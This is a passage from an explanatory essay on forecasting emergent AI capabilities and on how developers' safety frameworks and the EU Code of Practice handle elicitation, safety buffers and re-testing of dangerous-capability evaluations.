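Accuracy stays at its floor, B, until the loss drops below E, and then rises in a straight line. Fine-tuning on D examples changes the position of the bend, which they model as

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

They fine-tune weak models on various amounts of data, estimate k, α and C, and then calculate E for a D as small as the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. That gives the loss at which prompting alone should start to work.

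Snell and colleagues tested their forecasts on snapshots taken during the training of OpenLLaMA, an open series of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They made the forecasts from the 3-billion-parameter snapshots and checked them against the larger models, which had learned the tasks by the end of training. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss, which they counted as a success.

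To find out how far ahead the method works, the researchers repeated the forecasts without the later snapshots. The method still succeeded from models with 4.3 times less training compute than the first successful model on MMLU, and 3.9 times less on GSM8K. The gap was only 2.3 times on CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. These are best cases, since each is the earliest forecast that turned out right. On GSM8K, a failed forecast lay between two successful ones, and someone forecasting a real future model would not know whether their forecast was right.

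A factor of two to four in compute gives little warning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated, very roughly, that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, the method gives only four to ten months' warning, even if developers never increase their training budgets. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with OpenAI's forecasts, which covered a 1,000-fold range of compute but were possible only because smaller models had already begun to succeed.

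The Llama 2 models solved almost none of the programming problems in the APPS set, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16%. Snell and colleagues also used fine-tuned versions to predict that a Llama 2 trained on the same data would start to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast because Meta never released a Llama 2 of that size. The case does show that fine-tuning also shifts the point at which models start to succeed on a harder task.

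The method forecasts when an ability will appear under one kind of prompting. Forecasting a technique's benefit would take two such forecasts, one with the technique and one without, and the result would be subject to the uncertainty in both. Snell and colleagues warn that the method may fail for models trained by distillation, as many small models now are. It may also do worse on agent tasks, because these require combining many skills, and fine-tuning on one task at a time may not teach a model to do that.

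### Recent predictions and unknown techniques

Predictions from 2026 have used simpler rules. Starace's rule that stronger models depend less on their harness failed on harder questions. The headroom that Qian and colleagues measured is a fair guide to how much a harness will help, though partly for arithmetical reasons. The UK's AI Security Institute suggests using elicitation as a forecast that takes few resources, because what a model can do now with a lot of help may indicate what later models will be able to do. It describes this approach as promising but has not yet turned it into a tested method.

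None of these approaches can predict a technique that doesn't exist yet. Both Ruan's and Snell's methods start from scores that models have already achieved in the relevant setting, and in 2020 nobody had scores for chain-of-thought prompting. Forecasters can only assume that future techniques are likely to resemble past ones. In the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, most techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, so another gain of that size would not be surprising. The survey gives little indication of which tasks the next technique will help with or how large a model it will need.

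### Safety buffers and stronger tests

Because future techniques are unpredictable, Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer. A developer would introduce protective measures when a model reaches a capability somewhat below the level experts consider dangerous. If T is the dangerous score on a test and b is the buffer, the measures apply to any model that scores T − b or higher. The measures will be in place before a model reaches T as long as later techniques raise its score by no more than b.

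One reason for the proposal is that many people can improve a finished model. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as training, so improving such a model would take less than $500,000 of compute, excluding people's time.

A buffer only has to cover the capabilities that testers failed to elicit, so a more thorough test can have a smaller one. Under the AI Security Institute's checklist for its own elicitation experiments, researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and use separate tasks for developing prompts and for scoring. They look for gross failures they can fix, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. They also record techniques that didn't work, so colleagues don't repeat them. The institute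 also varies the amount of help, since a skilled group with plenty of computing power can get more out of a model than an amateur.

Safety tests sometimes omit well-known techniques. In an October 2024 review on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) reported that some of its safety tests had lacked chain-of-thought prompting, which was by then more than two years old, or best-of-N, which means taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that there was a low risk it had seriously underestimated its models, and said it had begun to track such gaps. If a buffer has to make up for missing well-known techniques, less of it is left for new ones.

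METR (2025) includes both precautions in its outline of a company safety framework. Under the outline, a company uses state-of-the-art elicitation to avoid underestimating its models, adds appropriate safety margins, and defines in advance when during development and deployment it will run light or full tests. The outline doesn't specify the size of the margins.

### What companies and the EU require

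Three leading developers have published frameworks that cover elicitation: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026). The table compares their rules.

| Company | Strength of elicitation | Margin for later improvement | Re-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
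| Anthropic | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk; no specific standard | None specified | A risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI | Highest settings, best available harnesses and a version of the model that rarely refuses; fine-tuning if the company will release the weights | No specific size, but treats each result as a lower bound | New frontier models, major changes in deployment, and updates with unexpectedly large gains; reassessment as needed when techniques change |
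| Google DeepMind | Appropriate harnesses, computation and other aids, to match the systems people are likely to build | Alert thresholds that should give warning before the critical level; the company can adjust them | Before a new frontier model's first release, and for later versions that are materially more capable |

OpenAI's rules are the most specific about how hard to test. They are also the only ones of the three that commit the company to watching for new elicitation techniques, though OpenAI decides when one warrants a new test. Google DeepMind reassesses mainly when a model changes. A new public harness for an unchanged model would not by itself require a new assessment, but the company also monitors how people use its models after release and may test more often if progress speeds up.

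OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI (2026) still described in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting the framework, after a model called Astra neared the critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had previously thought that Astra might be at that level, and its *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, placed the model there. The company attributes the new classification to more evidence and further evaluations, so an early test of a powerful model may not settle its classification.

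Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) must use elicitation that is at least state of the art, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The methods must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the company expects people to use it. Examples include more computation at test time, better harnesses and tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. "State of the art" is a useful standard because it rises as techniques improve, so a test that meets it in January could fall short by June.

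Companies may comply with the EU's AI Act by following the code or by other means. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from August 2, 2026, including by requesting access to models or recalling them.

### How fixed margins fell out of use

Earlier company rules included more numbers. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set aside 1% of compute for elicitation and called for a sixfold buffer. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from 2024, set a goal of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computation, so tripling both compute and algorithmic efficiency is a ninefold increase.

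In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both of its figures with a requirement to match the efforts of likely attackers and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the results. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. In one area of risk, its tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required only that a model without stronger safeguards be "sufficiently far away" from the dangerous thresholds, and the 2026 version has no general margin.

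Evidence about elicitation supports Anthropic's doubts about using a single number. Suppose a tester in 2022 had measured chain-of-thought prompting on PaLM 62B and adopted its gain of about 20 points as a standard margin. That margin would have been 19 points too small for PaLM 540B, which gained 39, and 15 points too large for gpt-4o, which gained five in Khan's test. Too small a margin can let a dangerous model through without safeguards, and too large a margin puts unnecessary restrictions on a harmless one. These scores are for school mathematics, and gains on tests of help with weapons or hacking might follow a different pattern, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to be more regular.

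Stating the margin as a multiple of compute doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic called its sixfold figure a scaling buffer, and it would have been a small allowance for new techniques, since most techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey gave gains of more than fivefold. A model may also gain from several techniques at once. And the compute-equivalent gain from written steps appears to have more than tripled between PaLM 62B and PaLM 540B, so even a margin based on a careful measurement of the smaller model would have been too small for the larger one.

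Anthropic considered the missing buffer a minimal risk in 2024 because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. That reasoning is weakest for a technique that helps only models above a certain size, because tests on earlier, smaller models would show no gain, and the first model to benefit would also be the most capable so far.

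Testers could instead base the margin on the model under test, by measuring its score with simple prompts, with the best available harness, and after fine-tuning on the task. They could treat a large spread as a sign that later techniques may add more. Snell and colleagues' results give this some support, since fine-tuning a weak model revealed abilities that prompting would reach only in a stronger one. But the fine-tuned score isn't a reliable upper limit. Fine-tuning data for dangerous tasks may be scarce, and a stronger model released next year could supply better solutions to train on than anything available today. The score can also be too high, because fine-tuning may teach the model something that no prompt could have drawn out.

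### Fixed margins or new tests

Despite these problems, there is a good case for a fixed margin. A regulator can write one margin into a rule for every company, whereas words like "appropriate" leave much more to the company being judged. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, lets the company update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. That may often be the right decision, but outsiders would find it hard to tell when it isn't. A fixed margin also protects people before a new technique appears, whereas a new test can only come afterwards.

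Still, a fixed margin is harder to verify than to set. To show that a model is six times below a threshold, a company needs to know how the relevant ability grows with compute, and current methods can forecast that only over short ranges of compute. Anthropic failed to establish the buffer in one area, which suggests that the problem arises in practice as well as in theory.

Re-testing a model when a major technique appears avoids the need to forecast the technique's benefit, because testers can measure it directly. The main drawback is the time and skilled staff it requires. Anthropic found that testing every three months pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and lengthened the interval to six months. Re-testing for every new prompt or harness would be worse, so the rule would need to define "major". A technique could count as major if it raised comparable models' scores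 on public benchmarks by more than a set amount. Those results would have to come from large models, because a technique that works only above a certain scale would look useless on the small models that most outside researchers can afford to run.

Re-testing can work well for a model that people can use only through a company's servers. If the new result is alarming, the company can add safeguards or withdraw the model, so the margin only has to cover improvements made before the next test. With a report every three to six months, that could be up to half a year of new techniques.

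Once a company has published a model's weights, it can warn people about what a later test finds, but it can't withdraw the model. The safety margin at release therefore has to cover every technique that anyone will ever apply to the model, and nobody knows how to estimate that. OpenAI's rule of including fine-tuning in its tests before it releases weights is sensible, because the tests then at least measure what outsiders could do with the model on the first day.
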